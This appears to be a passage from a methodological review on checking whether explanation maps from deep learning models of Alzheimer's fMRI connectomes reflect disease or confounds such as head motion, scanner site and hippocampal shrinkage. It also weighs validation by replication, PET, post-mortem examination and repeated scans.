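The effects of head motion can resemble those of Alzheimer's disease more closely. Motion tends to weaken the measured correlation between distant regions and strengthen it between nearby ones. The posterior cingulate and the medial prefrontal cortex, two hubs of the default mode network, are far apart. If patients move more, motion will weaken the measured connection between them, which is what many readers expect Alzheimer's to do. A useful check is to train a model on each person's average head movement alone. If it predicts the diagnosis almost as well as a model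 trained on the connectome, the map needs an explanation other than disease. Excluding everyone who moved a lot is less satisfactory because it may leave mainly the mildest patients.

Scanner site matters when the proportion of patients differs between hospitals. Functional MRI loses signal near the air-filled spaces above the nose and ears, which affects the orbitofrontal cortex and the lower and inner temporal lobes. The amount lost depends on scanner settings. If one hospital scanned most of the patients and lost more signal in these regions, a network could learn to recognise that hospital. Its map would then highlight the temporal lobe, as expected for Alzheimer's. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe COVID-19 chest X-ray models whose maps exposed such shortcuts by highlighting the image edges, diaphragm and heart instead of the lungs. A shortcut would be harder to spot in a connectome,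 which has no obviously irrelevant area.

Earlier work that Chan and colleagues cite found that highlighted features in pooled datasets lean towards the largest site, and that software for removing differences between sites can change which features stand out. Agreement between sites is not enough either, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Site Agreement*, because each connectome is itself an estimate from one short recording. They resample blocks of time from each person's scan, rebuild the connectome, and measure how much each connection pattern's contribution to the prediction changes. Their score is, apart from a tiny constant,

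q = T / (T + D)

D is the average squared change in a pattern's contribution after resampling. T combines the variation among people in the same group with the separation between groups. A pattern scores 1 if its contribution doesn't change and 0.5 if D equals T. During training, Wang and colleagues give more weight to patterns that predict well and score highly at both sites in a pair. On four multi-site datasets, none of them about dementia, this improved accuracy by up to 3.8 per cent relative to competing methods at sites left out of training. Dementia researchers could use the same resampling to test whether a highlighted connection depends on which minutes of the scan they analyse.

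The shrinking of the hippocampus is different because it is a real effect of Alzheimer's disease. As the tissue shrinks, an atlas region drawn for a healthy brain includes more of the surrounding fluid. If a share p of the region's signal comes from the hippocampus and the rest from unrelated fluid signal of equal variance, the measured correlation with another region becomes

r_measured = r_true · p / √(p² + (1 − p)²)

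A true correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.46 when p is 0.7 and to 0.35 when p is 0.5. The network would correctly use the hippocampal connection, and patients would really differ in it, but the hippocampus might not have become disconnected. An ordinary MRI scan would provide the same information through the region's volume. Fitting the region to each person's anatomy, then testing whether the connection still predicts diagnosis after accounting for hippocampal volume, would distinguish disconnection from shrinkage.

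### Checks from outside the model

Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) write in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* that neuroimaging has no agreed way to validate post-hoc explanations. Several independent measurements could still support or undermine a claim about dementia, though each has its own weaknesses.

The easiest check is to fix the list of regions or connections from ADNI, then test only those in OASIS-3, including whether each difference has the same direction. The second cohort needs to be larger than the first, because the largest differences in the first are partly due to chance. Suppose a study with 50 people per group selects a connection that differs by 0.80 standard deviations. Under the smaller effects in the table above, the map's reliability is 0.36, so the best guess for the true difference is 0.36 × 0.80, or 0.29. A second study of the same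 size would find a significant difference in the expected direction only about four times in ten. One failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a single connection, but if most of the list failed to replicate, that would be a serious problem.

When Sim and colleagues moved MuHL between phases of ADNI, they tested its accuracy but not its map. In the psychiatric literature, Chan and colleagues found that most studies did not test their models on a separate dataset. They add that a model can also perform poorly in a new cohort because the patients really differ, since it may have learned features of one subtype.

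PET can measure the disease more directly, using a radioactive tracer that binds to amyloid or tau. Researchers can then compare a region's importance score with the amount of protein there. Tau is usually the better comparison for a map of symptomatic disease, because its location matches tissue loss and symptoms more closely than amyloid's does. Neighbouring regions have similar scores and similar protein levels, which can make a correlation across regions seem more meaningful than it is. Researchers can account for this by comparing the correlation with those obtained after rotating one map to random positions on the cortex. A more demanding test is whether, among individual patients, those with more tau in the precuneus also have weaker precuneus connections.

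PET can independently confirm a model's explanation only if the model's input did not include the PET data. MuHL's input included amyloid and tau, so its high scores for tracer-rich regions are not independent confirmation. Researchers could also use PET to test the labels by removing patients without amyloid and healthy volunteers who have it, retraining the network, and seeing whether the map changes. If the original regions are no longer highlighted, they may have reflected other causes of memory loss.

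Post-mortem examination shows plaques, tangles and vascular damage directly, and it can distinguish coexisting diseases better than a scan. But only some participants donate their brains, and death may come years after the scan, by which time the disease has spread. A region with few tangles at an early scan may be full of them at death. Post-mortem examination is therefore better for identifying which disease a person had than for determining how far it had spread when they were scanned.

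Repeated scans are the best way to study the order in which the brain changes. Rahman and colleagues use Alzheimer's to show how a model's task can fail to match a scientist's aim. Someone who wants to understand the stages of the disease may end up training a classifier to tell patients from healthy people. To claim that a connection changes early, researchers need scans of people who were still well and later declined, and of people who stayed well.

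Suppressors can mislead here too. Haufe and colleagues describe a classifier that compares brain activity before and after a stimulus and gives large weights to both periods, although the activity beforehand contains no information about the stimulus. The same can happen with two scans. Suppose a connection is equally strong in both groups at the first scan and has weakened by the second only in people who later develop dementia. A model would weight both scans heavily, because subtracting the second from the first measures the change. Its map would wrongly suggest that the disease was already visible at the first scan.

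Among the dementia studies described here, the OASIS-3 study by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to a longitudinal check, but it relied partly on reconstructed data, and its progressive group included people who already had MCI. A stricter test would use only real scans taken before each person's diagnosis changed and compare each highlighted connection between future patients and people of the same age who stayed healthy.
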